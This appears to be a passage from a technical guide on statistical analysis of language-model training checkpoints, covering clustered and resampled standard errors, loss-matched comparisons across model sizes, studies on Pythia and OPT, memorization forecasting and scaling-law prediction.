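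When runs differ in length, x_rt needs to be split into the run's average and the checkpoint's distance from that average. The coefficient on the distance comes only from change within runs, while the coefficient on the average comes from comparing longer and shorter runs, which may also differ in recipe.

If every checkpoint is tested on the same questions, the researcher can model each answer and add c_i + d_i·x_rt for question i. The term c_i is the question's general difficulty, which doesn't affect the slope, and d_i allows scores to rise faster on some questions than on others. If the slopes of individual questions have a standard deviation of 15 points, a test of 100 questions adds a standard error of 1.5 points to the average slope. All the runs share that error, so it doesn't show up in the spread of the five slopes. The interval from −1.4 to 6.2 therefore applies only to these questions,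 and an interval for other questions of the same kind would be wider.

### Clustered errors, resampling and leaving runs out

Other methods pool all the checkpoints to estimate the slope and account for the dependence between checkpoints only when calculating the slope's uncertainty. The table shows their results for the five runs.

| Method | Standard error | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checkpoints, with or without a random intercept | 0.59 | 1.3 to 3.5 |
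| Random slopes, maximum likelihood, 1.96 standard errors | 1.22 | 0.0 to 4.8 |
| Resampling whole runs, middle 95 percent of results | 1.22 | −0.2 to 4.6 |
| Errors clustered by run, 1.96 standard errors | 1.37 | −0.3 to 5.1 |
| Leaving out one run at a time, 2.78 standard errors | 1.36 | −1.4 to 6.2 |
| One slope per run, 2.78 standard errors | 1.36 | −1.4 to 6.2 |

Clustered standard errors start from each checkpoint's residual, its distance from the common line. For each run, the researcher multiplies every residual by that checkpoint's distance from the average of x and adds up the products to get s_r. The variance of the slope is then

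c·Σ s_r² / [Σ (x_rt − x̄)²]²

where c is a small-sample correction, close to R/(R − 1) when there are many checkpoints. Residuals from the same run can depend on one another in any way at all, because only their sum enters the formula. The method does assume that the runs are independent of each other.

That assumption fails when several assistants are post-trained from one pretraining run, so each cluster should be a pretraining run. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that clustering too finely makes false positives common, and increasingly common as observations are added to a fixed number of clusters. Using the broadest possible clusters can also be risky, because it may leave very few clusters, and clustered standard errors then tend to be too small. The fitted line is pulled toward the runs in the data, which shrinks their residuals. The correction c compensates for this when runs are alike,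 but works less well when one run has far more checkpoints than the others or a much larger model.

Resampling, or bootstrapping, by run means drawing five runs from the five with replacement, keeping all the checkpoints of each run drawn, refitting the slope, and repeating this many times. Resampling individual checkpoints would bring back the false assumption that they are independent. With so few runs, a typical draw contains only three or four different ones, and the refitted slopes vary too little. The method can also fail when comparing groups of runs. If two runs out of ten used filtered text, about 11 percent of draws would contain neither, so they couldn't be used to estimate the effect of filtering. *Testing the Significance of the Difference-in-Differences Coefficient via Doubly Randomised Inference* (2025) describes this problem for studies that compare changes in treated and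 untreated groups, and warns that discarding such draws can bias the variance.

For most regressions with clustered data, MacKinnon and colleagues recommend including a variant called the wild cluster bootstrap. It computes residuals as if there were no trend, then, for each run, randomly keeps or reverses the signs of all its residuals. In the example, this amounts to keeping or reversing the sign of each run's slope. Of the 32 possible combinations, 6 give a mean slope at least as far from zero as 2.4, so the p-value is 0.19. Even if all five slopes had been positive, the p-value could not have been lower than 2/32, or 0.06, so five runs are too few for this test to reach the 0.05 threshold.

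Leaving out one run at a time, known as the jackknife, gives mean slopes of 1.5, 2.75, 2.0, 3.5 and 2.25. The standard error comes from how far these lie from 2.4:

SE² = (R − 1)/R · Σ (β̂_(r) − β̂)²

where β̂ is the slope from all the runs and β̂_(r) the slope without run r. In simulations, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023), in *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference*, found that methods based on the jackknife can be much more reliable than the usual ones when clusters are few or very unequal. The jackknife can't supply the missing runs, though. It still needs the multiplier of 2.78, and in a size suite, leaving out the largest model may change the range of sizes so much that the result says little about seeds.

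The results of each run are worth reporting separately. Without the run whose slope was −2, the interval for the other four is 0.2 to 6.8, which excludes zero, so whether the trend is significant depends on a single seed.

### What one run can support

Researchers can't estimate τ_b from one run, so they can't calculate an interval for the recipe. In the example, assuming independent residuals, a researcher who had only the run with slope 6 would calculate an interval of 3.5 to 8.5, and one who had only the run with slope −2 would calculate −4.5 to 0.5. Both intervals could be correct for their own runs, but they don't overlap, and neither contains the five-run average of 2.4.

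A single run is still good evidence about its own history, and it can also refute a general claim. For example, if sycophancy falls during one well-measured run on a certain corpus, that disproves the claim that training on that corpus always makes models more sycophantic.

To put a range on a training recipe's average slope from a single run, the researcher has to use other runs to estimate how much slopes vary. If repeated runs of a smaller model had slopes with a standard deviation of 3 points, a slope of 6 in a single large run would suggest that the recipe's average slope is between about 0 and 12. This range assumes the standard deviation is exactly 3 points at both model sizes, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

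### 312 measurements from 27 runs

Marosi and Antal (2026) had to deal with this kind of dependence in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They trained models without the training signal for one skill, such as responding to check in chess, and restored that signal at various checkpoints. They then measured how many tokens the model needed to reach a set level of skill, as a share of the tokens a new model of the same size needed from the start.

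They wanted to know how this quantity depends on a model's general progress. To measure a model's progress, they took a second model of the same size that had received the skill's examples throughout training, at the point where its loss on everything else matched the first model's. They recorded how far the second model's log odds for the skill were above the target level, in logits (units of log odds).

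The main fit used 312 measurements from only 27 source runs: 12 on chess, 11 on web text and 4 on SMILES, a text notation for molecules. Marosi and Antal treated the training run as the unit of replication and gave each source run a random intercept. Per logit of progress, the cost fell by 1.12 ± 0.04 powers of ten in chess, 0.91 ± 0.04 in web text and 0.59 ± 0.07 in SMILES (± standard error).

They also fitted each domain by ordinary least squares and reported the larger of the ordinary and clustered standard errors. This raised the standard error to 0.06 for web text and 0.09 for SMILES. This precaution is sensible because a clustered error from four runs could easily be too small by chance.

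The model has no random slope, so the standard errors from the main fit may be too small if the relation differs between source runs. SMILES has one source run at each of four sizes, and the paper gives a separate rate for each (0.74, 0.57, 0.47 and 0.52), which allows a rough check. These four rates have a mean of 0.58, with a 95 percent interval from 0.39 to 0.76. The main fit's standard error implies a somewhat narrower interval, from 0.45 to 0.73. With either interval, the cost falls more slowly per logit in SMILES than in chess, so the missing random slope doesn't undermine that comparison.

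To estimate the effect of model size, Marosi and Antal first fitted one line for progress to all three domains, then related the residuals to the number of parameters. At the same level of progress, the cost fell by 0.28 ± 0.09 powers of ten for each tenfold increase in size, with errors clustered by source run. Fitting progress and size together would have been safer, because if larger models also tend to be further along, fitting progress first attributes part of the effect of size to progress.

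In another comparison, they found that two chess models that had kept 3 percent of the examples needed about a quarter as much training as models that had kept none, with an interval from 0.21 to 0.31. Two models are too few to estimate variation between runs, so they estimated it from the larger comparison group, leaving out each source run in turn, and assumed that it applied to both groups.

Some of their largest experiments had only one run. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without most documents on the programming language Rust wrote code that compiled in 17.6 percent of attempts (interval 15.0 to 20.2). For the unfiltered model, the figure was 44.7 percent (interval 40.4 to 49.1). The intervals come from resampling the 212 programming tasks, so they show that these two models differ on tasks of this kind but don't include variation between training runs.

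### Six seeds and a trend that reverses

*A Quantitative Experimental Repeated Measures Study of Training Dynamics* (Dwyer, 2026) reports six training runs of a Llama-style model with 4.26 million parameters on TinyStories, a corpus of short stories. The runs differed only in their seed. Each had 21 measurements over 20 million tokens, for a total of 126 across the six runs. The average validation loss fell from 8.36 before training to 2.80 at 4 million tokens, then rose to 3.90 by the end. A straight line would be the wrong summary of these results, since a line through the first and last points would show a large improvement and a line from 4 million tokens onward would show a steady deterioration.

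Dwyer used a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which tests whether the average loss is the same at every measurement while treating each seed as a subject measured many times. This accounts for the grouping of the data and doesn't assume a straight line. The F statistic was about 10,031, but the test only rejects the hypothesis that training made no difference to the loss at any point, which nobody would have believed. Most of the statistic's size must come from the initial fall in loss.

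The standard version of the test also assumes sphericity, meaning that the difference between any two measurements varies equally across seeds. Dwyer reports that the data passed a check for sphericity and also reports a correction for violations. But six seeds are too few to check this for 21 measurements, because there are 20 independent differences to compare and only five degrees of freedom between seeds. The conclusion that loss changed over training is still safe, since an F of 10,031 would be significant even under the most severe correction, which leaves one and five degrees of freedom. With a smaller effect, the choice of correction could matter. Dwyer also fitted a mixed-effects model, grouped by seed, and reached the same conclusion.

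We can test whether the late rise is real by using one number per run, the change in loss between 4 million tokens and the end. Loss rose by 1.10 on average. Its standard deviation across seeds was 0.017 at 4 million tokens and 0.036 at the end, so the standard deviation of the change can't be above 0.053. With six seeds, the 95 percent interval is no wider than 1.10 ± 0.06, so the rise is well established for this recipe. All six runs shared a corpus and a learning-rate schedule, so repeating the seeds can't show whether either caused the rise. Dwyer lists both, along with model size, as possible explanations.

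### Three models per paper

The same problem arises with finished models. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. It uses published results for about 231 models, but some papers contributed many models built in much the same way, including one that contributed 14. Such models share a team, a recipe and an evaluation procedure, just as checkpoints share a run.

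To address this, they kept at most three models per paper. This removed about 50 models according to the main text, or about 35 according to an appendix. On the remaining data, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

They tested the limit by modeling the dependence directly. This version assumes the same correlation between the errors of any two models from the same paper and none between papers, and it resamples whole papers to obtain the interval. The halving time was 8.1 months, with an interval from 2.9 to 13.8. The two estimates agree well, though the lower end of the interval moved noticeably. The interval came from only 100 resamples, so a few unusual draws could have caused that shift.

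Ho and colleagues put the correlation within a paper at about 0.45, which they call not very strong, but it still has a considerable effect. By the effective-sample-size formula for repeated measurements, 14 models with that correlation provide as much information for estimating an average as about 2.0 independent models, and three provide as much as about 1.6. Keeping only three of the 14 therefore loses the equivalent of less than half an independent model, and it prevents one paper from dominating the fit.

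A similar limit works for checkpoints when the comparison is between runs. It loses more precision when estimating a slope within runs, which needs checkpoints far apart in training. In the five-run example, keeping only three checkpoints per run, at the beginning, middle and end, would raise the standard error of the mean slope from 1.36 to about 1.7, but would require only a tenth of the evaluations.

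## Testing whether change during training mirrors change with model size

A regression can estimate separate effects for training tokens and model size without showing whether the two change a model in the same way. Researchers who use checkpoints in place of smaller or larger models usually rely on the hypothesis that models with equal loss behave alike, whatever their size. In symbols, a behavior score m depends only on the loss L:

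m = g(L)

where g is a single curve that all model sizes share. Parameters and tokens then affect behavior only by lowering the loss. If this is right, plots of the score against loss for different sizes fall on top of each other, and an early checkpoint of a large model can stand in for a smaller finished one.

Two models with the same loss can still behave differently. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, while a behavior depends on the probabilities a model gives to a few words after particular prompts. One model could reach a loss of 2.30 by predicting code well and fiction badly, and another could reach the same loss the other way round.

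The main rival hypothesis is that a behavior depends on how many tokens a model has trained on. If so, the curves line up when plotted against tokens. Alternatively, model size may matter in its own right, and the curves would then line up on neither axis.

### A loss-matched pair

A loss-matched comparison takes models of different sizes at checkpoints where their loss is equal. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula shows where such checkpoints should lie. Their published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a 1-billion-parameter model after 300 billion tokens, the size term A/N^α is 0.354 and the token term B/D^β is 0.251, so

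L = 1.69 + 0.354 + 0.251 = 2.30

For a model with 12 billion parameters, the size term is 0.152. To have the same loss, its token term must be 0.354 + 0.251 − 0.152, or 0.453, and solving 410.7/D^0.28 = 0.453 gives about 36 billion tokens. If the hypothesis is right, the two models should behave alike, although the smaller one has trained on eight times as much text.

Even with unlimited text, the 1-billion-parameter model's loss could not go below 1.69 + 0.354, or 2.04. It would need about 100 trillion tokens to reach 2.09, which the 12-billion-parameter model reaches after 300 billion. A 70-million-parameter model's loss levels off at 2.56, and the 12-billion-parameter model passes that after only 7 billion tokens. If the 1- and 12-billion-parameter models are both trained on 300 billion tokens, comparing them can test the hypothesis on only about the first eighth of the larger model's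 run, because after that the larger model's loss is lower than any the smaller model reaches.

These constants are only illustrative, because later work has revised them. Hoffmann and colleagues ran an optimizer from 4,500 combinations of starting values and kept the best result. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes this grid of starting values as entirely heuristic. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate the fit and found that the optimizer had stopped too early and that rounding the published constants had biased the predictions. Confidence intervals as narrow as those originally reported would have required over 600,000 experiments.

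In the example above, the rounded α of 0.34 could stand for anything from 0.335 to 0.345, which puts the matching checkpoint anywhere between 31 and 42 billion tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) nevertheless concludes that Hoffmann's advice on how to divide compute between parameters and tokens is robust. To match checkpoints, though, researchers should measure each one's loss directly, which also accounts for the learning-rate schedule.

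### Evidence that loss is enough

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, tested the hypothesis on OPT, a family of models from Meta. They evaluated 147 checkpoints from six models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. They measured loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so a perplexity of 8 corresponds to a loss of 2.08. They measured behavior as average accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, with two worked examples before each question.

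The six models' accuracy curves largely overlapped when plotted against perplexity, but separated on other axes. Larger models did better at the same number of training tokens, while smaller models, except the smallest, did better at the same amount of compute. So the choice between tokens and compute as the axis affects whether size looks like an advantage.

On six of the tasks, accuracy stays low in the smaller finished models and then jumps at some larger size. During training, however, accuracy on these tasks rose gradually, mostly after perplexity fell below 8. The jump between finished models was partly a result of comparing only a few model sizes.

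Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens on 12 benchmarks. Scores for the three sizes fell on the same curve when plotted against training loss. On eight benchmarks, accuracy improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which cover exams and mathematical word problems in both languages, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. On the two exam benchmarks, this threshold remained when the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create it.

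They also trained 28 smaller models to completion, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. These are a valuable addition because each had its own full learning-rate schedule. Their scores also largely followed a common curve. But none of the 28 scored clearly above guessing on the four hard benchmarks, so the evidence that scores begin to rise at the same loss for every model size comes from three training runs.

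The pooled correlations between loss and score, which reach −0.996 on two benchmarks, are weaker evidence for the hypothesis than they seem. Loss falls and scores rise in every run, so the correlation would be strong even if the curve for one size lay a few points above the others. If the hypothesis is right, there should be no such gaps. Du and colleagues found one when they read values off the published plots for LLaMA, another Meta family. Early in training, the 65-billion-parameter model scored lower than smaller models with the same loss. Du and colleagues suggest that smoothing of the published curves may have caused the gap, which covers only the first tenth of that model's training.

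The largest test dates from 2025. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used over 6,000 checkpoints to study how loss on general text relates to loss on the correct answers of nine benchmarks. They fitted a curve of the form

L_task = K·(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

where E_text and E_task are the lowest losses that a model trained on that corpus could reach, and K and κ come out of the fit. Then they changed one part of the recipe at a time and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve. Changing model size made a negligible difference, as did switching between cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules. Changing the training data moved the curve a great deal.

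Two of their models show how much training data can matter. Both have 421 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens, one on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, and the other on C4, a more general web corpus. Their average losses on several kinds of text are almost equal, at 3.63 and 3.61, but their losses on the answers to MMLU exam questions are 2.14 for the FineWeb-Edu model and 5.04 for the C4 model. Equal loss is therefore weak evidence of similar behavior when the training data differ, and matching checkpoints from different developers by loss is unreliable. Du's threshold of 2.2 likewise applies only to models with the same corpus and tokenizer.

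Despite the number of checkpoints, the evidence on size is incomplete. Two of the FineWeb-Edu models have the same design but different sizes, 365 and 417 million parameters. Their average losses on text differ by only 0.09, but the smaller model's loss on MMLU answers is 1.28 higher. On the other four benchmarks listed for this pair, the gap is 0.13 or less. This could be because the MMLU curve is very steep, or because size has an effect that averaging over tasks hides. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also acknowledge that larger models might depart from the pattern, though they think this is unlikely.

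*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a second test, on much smaller transformers that learned to recall sequences from earlier in their input. Larger models acquired this ability after fewer training examples than smaller ones, but at about the same loss. On one version of the task, the model labeled "tiny" acquired it at a loss about 0.02 higher.

### Abilities that appear at the same token count

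The Pythia models show a different pattern for some simple abilities. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked four tasks across models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The models had to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", choose a pronoun that fits a name, make a verb agree with its subject, and give an end year for a war that is later than its start year. Above a certain size, which depended on the task, models of different sizes generally learned it after similar numbers of training tokens.

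The researchers also examined attention heads, the components that move information from earlier words to later ones, in the models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. In most of these models, heads that continue a repeated pattern appeared soon after 2 billion training tokens, and heads that copy the right name appeared between 2 and 8 billion. The abilities that depend on these heads emerged at about the same time.

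This is hard to reconcile with the loss hypothesis. By Hoffmann's formula, a 160-million-parameter model has a loss of 3.19 after 4 billion tokens, and a 12-billion-parameter model reaches that loss after about 0.7 billion. An ability that depended only on loss should therefore appear more than five times earlier in the larger model, and Pythia's checkpoints are close enough together at that stage to show this. The formula is unreliable so early in training, so the true difference may be smaller, but predictions based on loss and on tokens would match only if there were no difference at all. On the task with the two names, the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion, which is the opposite of what the loss hypothesis predicts.

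In *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*, Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak (2024) tested a related ability in eight Pythia models, the smallest with 14 million parameters. They gave each model a short story in which the same list of three nouns appeared twice and measured how much better it predicted the nouns the second time. Improvement generally began after about 1 billion training tokens, and the larger models reached their plateau at about 4 billion. The two smallest models did not reach theirs until about 20 billion, so small models can develop an ability later even when size does not affect the timing among larger ones.

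Changes later in training are less similar across model sizes. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) estimates how much training examples contribute to a model at different stages, using six sizes of Pythia trained on deduplicated text. Average contribution peaked in the middle of pretraining for every size except 160 million parameters, but when it peaked varied with size.

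One explanation is that even small models can learn simple copying and grammar, so how soon they do depends on the amount of training. Harder tasks would instead depend on reaching a loss that small models reach late or never. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models could learn, and all but the smallest models performed about equally well on them by the end of training. But results from Pythia can't confirm this explanation, because its models all saw the training data in the same order, which could also make an ability appear at the same token count in every size.

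### Text that only small models go on favoring

Xia and colleagues also searched for cases where models with equal loss behave differently. They first tried to create text to which small models would assign higher probability than large models do. They replaced words with random ones and used wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, but larger models assigned higher probabilities to these texts too.

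They then generated the text automatically. At every step they subtracted the 30-billion-parameter model's probability for each possible next token from the 125-million-parameter model's, discarded the negative results, and chose from the rest. The output was mostly grammatical but made little sense. One passage began "Fortunately, the day wasn't all" and continued "that great".

All the models improved at predicting such text early in training. The smallest model then stayed at that stage, while the larger ones began to assign the text lower probability. The 1.3-billion-parameter model clearly showed both phases. A trend based only on the smallest model's checkpoints would therefore have predicted the wrong direction of change for every larger model.

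This result alone could be a consequence of loss, since the smallest model never reaches the losses at which the others' curves turn. But the curves for these texts also diverged when the researchers plotted them against validation perplexity. Models of different sizes with equal loss gave the same nonsense different probabilities, which contradicts the hypothesis.

The procedure searches for the largest disagreement between two specific models, so it can't measure how common such disagreements are in ordinary use. Still, the pattern also held for intermediate sizes that weren't used to generate the text, and for finished models from a different family, GPT-Neo.

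Another exception is less convincing. The researchers selected tokens that the 1.3-billion-parameter model got worse at predicting after the first tenth of its training. At equal perplexity, larger models got worse at predicting these tokens and then improved, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model only got worse. But the researchers chose the tokens because that model got worse at them, so chance fluctuations in its predictions would make it look different from the others.

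### Scores that worsen during training

If model size and training affect scores the same way, a score that falls with model size should also fall during training. In *Emergent Inabilities*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) tested this on 12 tasks where other researchers had found that larger models do worse. They evaluated all eight sizes of Pythia at eight checkpoints, from 4 billion to 300 billion training tokens.

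Two of the tests come from TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model assigns higher probability to true statements than to popular misconceptions. For example, it has to rate rest and fluids above antibiotics as advice for a viral infection. In another test, Memo Trap, the model is told to change the ending of a familiar quotation, such as by completing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". It fails if it assigns higher probability to the ending it has memorized.

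On five of the 12 tests, accuracy fell with both more parameters and more training tokens, and it fell faster during training in larger models. The strongest result was on the version of TruthfulQA with several correct answers, where the t statistics were −24.7 for size, −23.9 for tokens and −12.0 for their interaction. These statistics overstate the evidence because they assume that 64 measurements from eight runs are independent.

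The faster decline in larger models doesn't prove that size matters beyond its effect on loss, because a curved relation between score and loss would produce the same pattern. In Hoffmann's formula, a doubling of tokens lowers the loss by the same amount in every size of model. If accuracy depends only on loss but falls more steeply as the loss gets lower, each doubling will reduce a large model's accuracy more than a small one's, because the large model's loss is already lower.

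On the remaining tests, change during training matches change with model size less closely. Four showed no clear pattern across models, even though Michaelov and Bergen had chosen them because larger models had done worse on them. On Resisting Correction, which asks a model to repeat a sentence without fixing its mistakes, accuracy generally rose with both size and training, but then fell only in the 12-billion-parameter model. Michaelov and Bergen cite results from a different model family in which only a 52-billion-parameter model began to decline on this test.

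Loss matching could show whether the decline requires a certain model size or only a certain loss. By the formula, the loss of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model falls below the final loss of the next smaller model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, after about 200 billion tokens. A decline that began after that point would be compatible with the loss hypothesis, because no smaller Pythia model reaches a loss that low, while an earlier decline would count against the hypothesis. Only two of the study's eight checkpoints, at 256 and 300 billion tokens, come after that point, so a closer look would require more of Pythia's published checkpoints.

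### Memorization along both axes

In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) compared the effects of training time and model size almost directly, using the Pythia models. They wanted to forecast which training passages a large model would memorize, so that a developer could stop a run that was going to reproduce private data. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given the passage's first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They tried to predict what the finished 12-billion-parameter model would memorize, using either finished smaller models or early checkpoints of the same model.

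Recall is the share of passages memorized by the finished 12-billion-parameter model that the predictor had also memorized. Precision is the share of the predictor's memorized passages that the finished model also memorized. Recall matters more here because the developer wrongly believes a missed passage is safe.

The finished 1-billion-parameter model had a recall of 0.512. The 12-billion-parameter model had a recall of 0.500 after 23 million of the 146 million training sequences, or about 47 billion tokens at 2,048 tokens per sequence.

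Of the two predictors, the finished 1-billion-parameter model achieved slightly higher recall and took about half as much compute. It trained on all the tokens with a twelfth of the parameters, so it took 8 percent of the compute of the full 12-billion-parameter run. The checkpoint took 23/146 of that compute, or 16 percent.

The table adds other predictors from the study, with the share of compute and the loss that Hoffmann's formula gives for each.

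| Predictor | Share of full compute | Loss by the formula | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished 1B | 8% | 2.30 | 0.512 | 0.931 |
| Finished 1.4B | 12% | 2.26 | 0.554 | 0.926 |
| 12B at 23 million sequences | 16% | 2.26 | 0.500 | 0.918 |
| Finished 2.8B | 23% | 2.19 | 0.658 | 0.909 |
| 12B at 44 million | 30% | 2.19 | 0.575 | 0.915 |
| Finished 6.9B | 58% | 2.12 | 0.795 | 0.884 |
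| 12B at 85 million | 58% | 2.13 | 0.711 | 0.911 |
| 12B at 105 million | 72% | 2.12 | 0.809 | 0.916 |

At similar compute, the smaller finished models have better recall. Biderman and colleagues report the same pattern across their full set of models. With budgets of about 10 percent of the full compute or more, the smallest model trained with a given budget was the best predictor. Below about 1 percent, larger models were better predictors.

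At equal predicted loss, the two kinds of predictor are closer in recall: 0.554 against 0.500 at a loss of 2.26, 0.658 against 0.575 at 2.19, and 0.795 against 0.809 at 2.12. Given how fast recall rises during the 12-billion-parameter run, an error of about 0.05 in the predicted loss would explain the largest gap. An error of that size is quite possible because the checkpoints' learning rate had not finished decaying. Memorization therefore seems to follow loss at least roughly, though measured losses would test this much better than the formula does.

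The two models have similar recall, but they may have memorized different passages. The 1-billion-parameter model memorized 51 percent of the final set and the checkpoint memorized 50 percent. Those halves could be nearly identical or have almost nothing in common. Only a direct comparison would show whether a smaller model memorizes the same text as an early checkpoint of a larger one, and the published recall figures don't include one.

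The two sets of figures may also not cover the same passages. Biderman and colleagues limited a heat map comparing checkpoints to the first 23 million sequences, because the earliest checkpoint had trained only on those. They don't state this limit for the recall figures, either for checkpoints or for finished models.

If the checkpoint figures cover all 146 million sequences, the earliest checkpoint had not yet trained on most of them. It could have reproduced those sequences only if they were predictable or resembled text it had already trained on, so its recall would be a poor measure of how well it retained its training data. Restricting the comparison to sequences it had trained on would probably raise its recall above that of the 1-billion-parameter model.

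If the figures for checkpoints cover only the first 23 million sequences and those for finished models cover all of them, the two predictors were scored on different sets of sequences. In their 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues cite later work showing that models are more likely to memorize text from late in training and gradually forget earlier text. The first 23 million sequences would then be a poor sample of what a finished model memorizes. A fair comparison would score both predictors on the same sequences, all from training before the checkpoint.

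The 2023 study concludes that much smaller models are not viable for this purpose and that partial checkpoints are "similarly ineffective predictors" once compute is taken into account. The 2026 paper summarizes the result more favorably, saying that checkpoints predict better than smaller finished models, but this is true only of late checkpoints. Recall reached 0.916 at 126 million sequences, higher than for any smaller model, but by then 86 percent of the compute had been used.

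An earlier draft of the study reported much higher recall for checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code. The favorable summary would fit those figures better than the corrected ones, though the 2026 paper gives no reason for it. The corrected figures are the right ones for comparing change during training with change across model sizes. A second set of Pythia models, trained on deduplicated text, gave similar results, with recall of 0.531 for the finished 1-billion-parameter model and 0.523 for the early checkpoint.

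### A test for other behaviors

A researcher can test the hypothesis for any behavior by checking whether model size still predicts the score after accounting for loss. All the models should share a training recipe, especially the training data. The researcher measures every checkpoint's loss on the same held-out text, fits one smooth curve of score against loss to all the checkpoints, and plots the residuals against model size. If the hypothesis is right, the residuals will scatter around zero at every model size. Otherwise, they will tend to be positive for some sizes and negative for others.

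The residual plot can hide part of an effect. Larger models have lower losses overall, so a curve fitted to loss alone will absorb some of the influence of size. To estimate the effect, it is better to fit both together:

m = g(L) + γ·log₁₀N

where γ is the change in score for a tenfold increase in parameters at equal loss. The standard error has to treat checkpoints from one run as dependent. A simpler version avoids that problem by choosing one loss that every run reaches, reading off each run's score at that loss, and fitting a line through these scores against log size.

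Suppose that models with 1, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters side with a mistaken user in 52, 57, 54 and 58 percent of trials when their loss is 2.30. These invented scores give a γ of 4.0 points, with a 95 percent interval from −8.8 to 16.8 because there are only two degrees of freedom. The effect isn't significant, but the interval includes effects larger than most trends anyone would want to study, so the result is no evidence that size doesn't matter. Before looking at the results, the researcher should decide what size of effect is small enough to ignore, and accept the hypothesis only if the whole interval lies within that limit.

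If γ is clearly different from zero, the cause may be the number of training tokens rather than model size. At a loss of 2.30, the largest model has trained on about 36 billion tokens and the smallest on 300 billion, so any behavior that depends on the amount of training text will differ between them. Plotting the scores against tokens as well helps distinguish the two causes. If the curves for different sizes line up on that plot, as they did for the simple abilities in Pythia, token count predicts the behavior better than loss does.

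The choice of model sizes determines how much of a training run the test can cover. By Hoffmann's formula, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model reaches the final loss of the 70-million-parameter model after about 2.4 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of its training. It reaches the final loss of the 6.9-billion-parameter model after about 200 billion tokens, so that pair can be compared over two thirds of the larger model's run. An effect of size is harder to detect between neighboring sizes because they differ less, but they can be matched at the losses where behavior that appears later in training develops.

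## Using checkpoints to forecast loss and benchmark scores

Checkpoints can help a developer forecast how a large model will turn out, even if training and model size change behavior in different ways. The forecast doesn't have to explain the change, and the developer can check it against the finished model. In the largest test so far, Choshen and colleagues found that scaling laws usually forecast loss better when fitted to whole training runs than when fitted only to the end of each run.

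### Forecasting the largest model in each family

They collected published losses for 485 models in more than 40 families, among them Pythia, OPT, OLMo and GPT-3, and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws using Hoffmann's formula. In each family with at least three models, they set aside every checkpoint of the largest size, fitted the formula's five constants to the smaller models, and forecast the largest model's loss. They scored the forecasts by absolute relative error:

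ARE = average of |L − L̂|/L

where L is the measured loss of the held-out model at a checkpoint and L̂ is the forecast. A forecast of 2.39 for a loss of 2.30 has an error of 3.9 percent. The measure treats forecasts that are too high and too low alike. Choshen and colleagues point out that this can make a law look less useful than it is, because a developer comparing two recipes will still choose correctly if both forecasts are too high by the same percentage.

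They regard an error of 4 percent as about the best one can expect, partly because repeated runs of the same model can differ by up to 3.5 percent. They consider errors of up to 20 percent good enough for many decisions, since some choices change results by far more than that. As a baseline, they assumed that the largest model would be no better than the best smaller one, which gave an average error of 18 percent.

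The 4 percent standard seems lenient. By Hoffmann's formula, doubling the training tokens of a 1-billion-parameter model from 150 to 300 billion lowers its loss by only 2.3 percent, so a forecast with a 4 percent error could miss the benefit entirely. Variation between seeds can also be much smaller than 3.5 percent, and it was less than a tenth of a percent in Luo and colleagues' runs.

### Which checkpoints helped

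To find out how much of each run to include, Choshen and colleagues fitted scaling laws to all the checkpoints and then to progressively shorter stretches at the end of training. Using only the end gave much worse forecasts across the model families. They otherwise saw no clear pattern in how much of the run to use, except that including the very beginning often made forecasts worse.

For some families, including OPT and Pythia, errors exceeded 15 percent even with all the remaining data. Removing checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens of each run (15 of the 154 checkpoints in Pythia) reduced these errors to between 4 and 10 percent. Removing fewer tokens gave noisier results, and removing more made little difference.

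They attribute the problem to spikes and temporary increases in loss early in training. The fitting method may add to it by minimizing squared errors, which makes missing one early checkpoint by 1 nat count as much as missing 10,000 later ones by 0.01 nats. But this is probably not the main cause, because the overall results were similar when they repeated the analysis with the Huber loss, which gives large errors less weight.

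A developer can also forecast a model's final loss from the first part of that model's training run. Choshen and colleagues found that this generally works once about a third of the run is complete, and they recommend it to anyone with the budget to train the target model that far.

An accurate forecast of final loss from the first third of a run is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the fall in loss has already happened by then. In Hoffmann's formula, a 1-billion-parameter model has a loss of 2.39 after 100 billion tokens and 2.30 after 300 billion. A developer who assumed that the loss would stop falling at 100 billion tokens would be off by 3.9 percent. Such a forecast is therefore useful only if its error is well below 4 percent.

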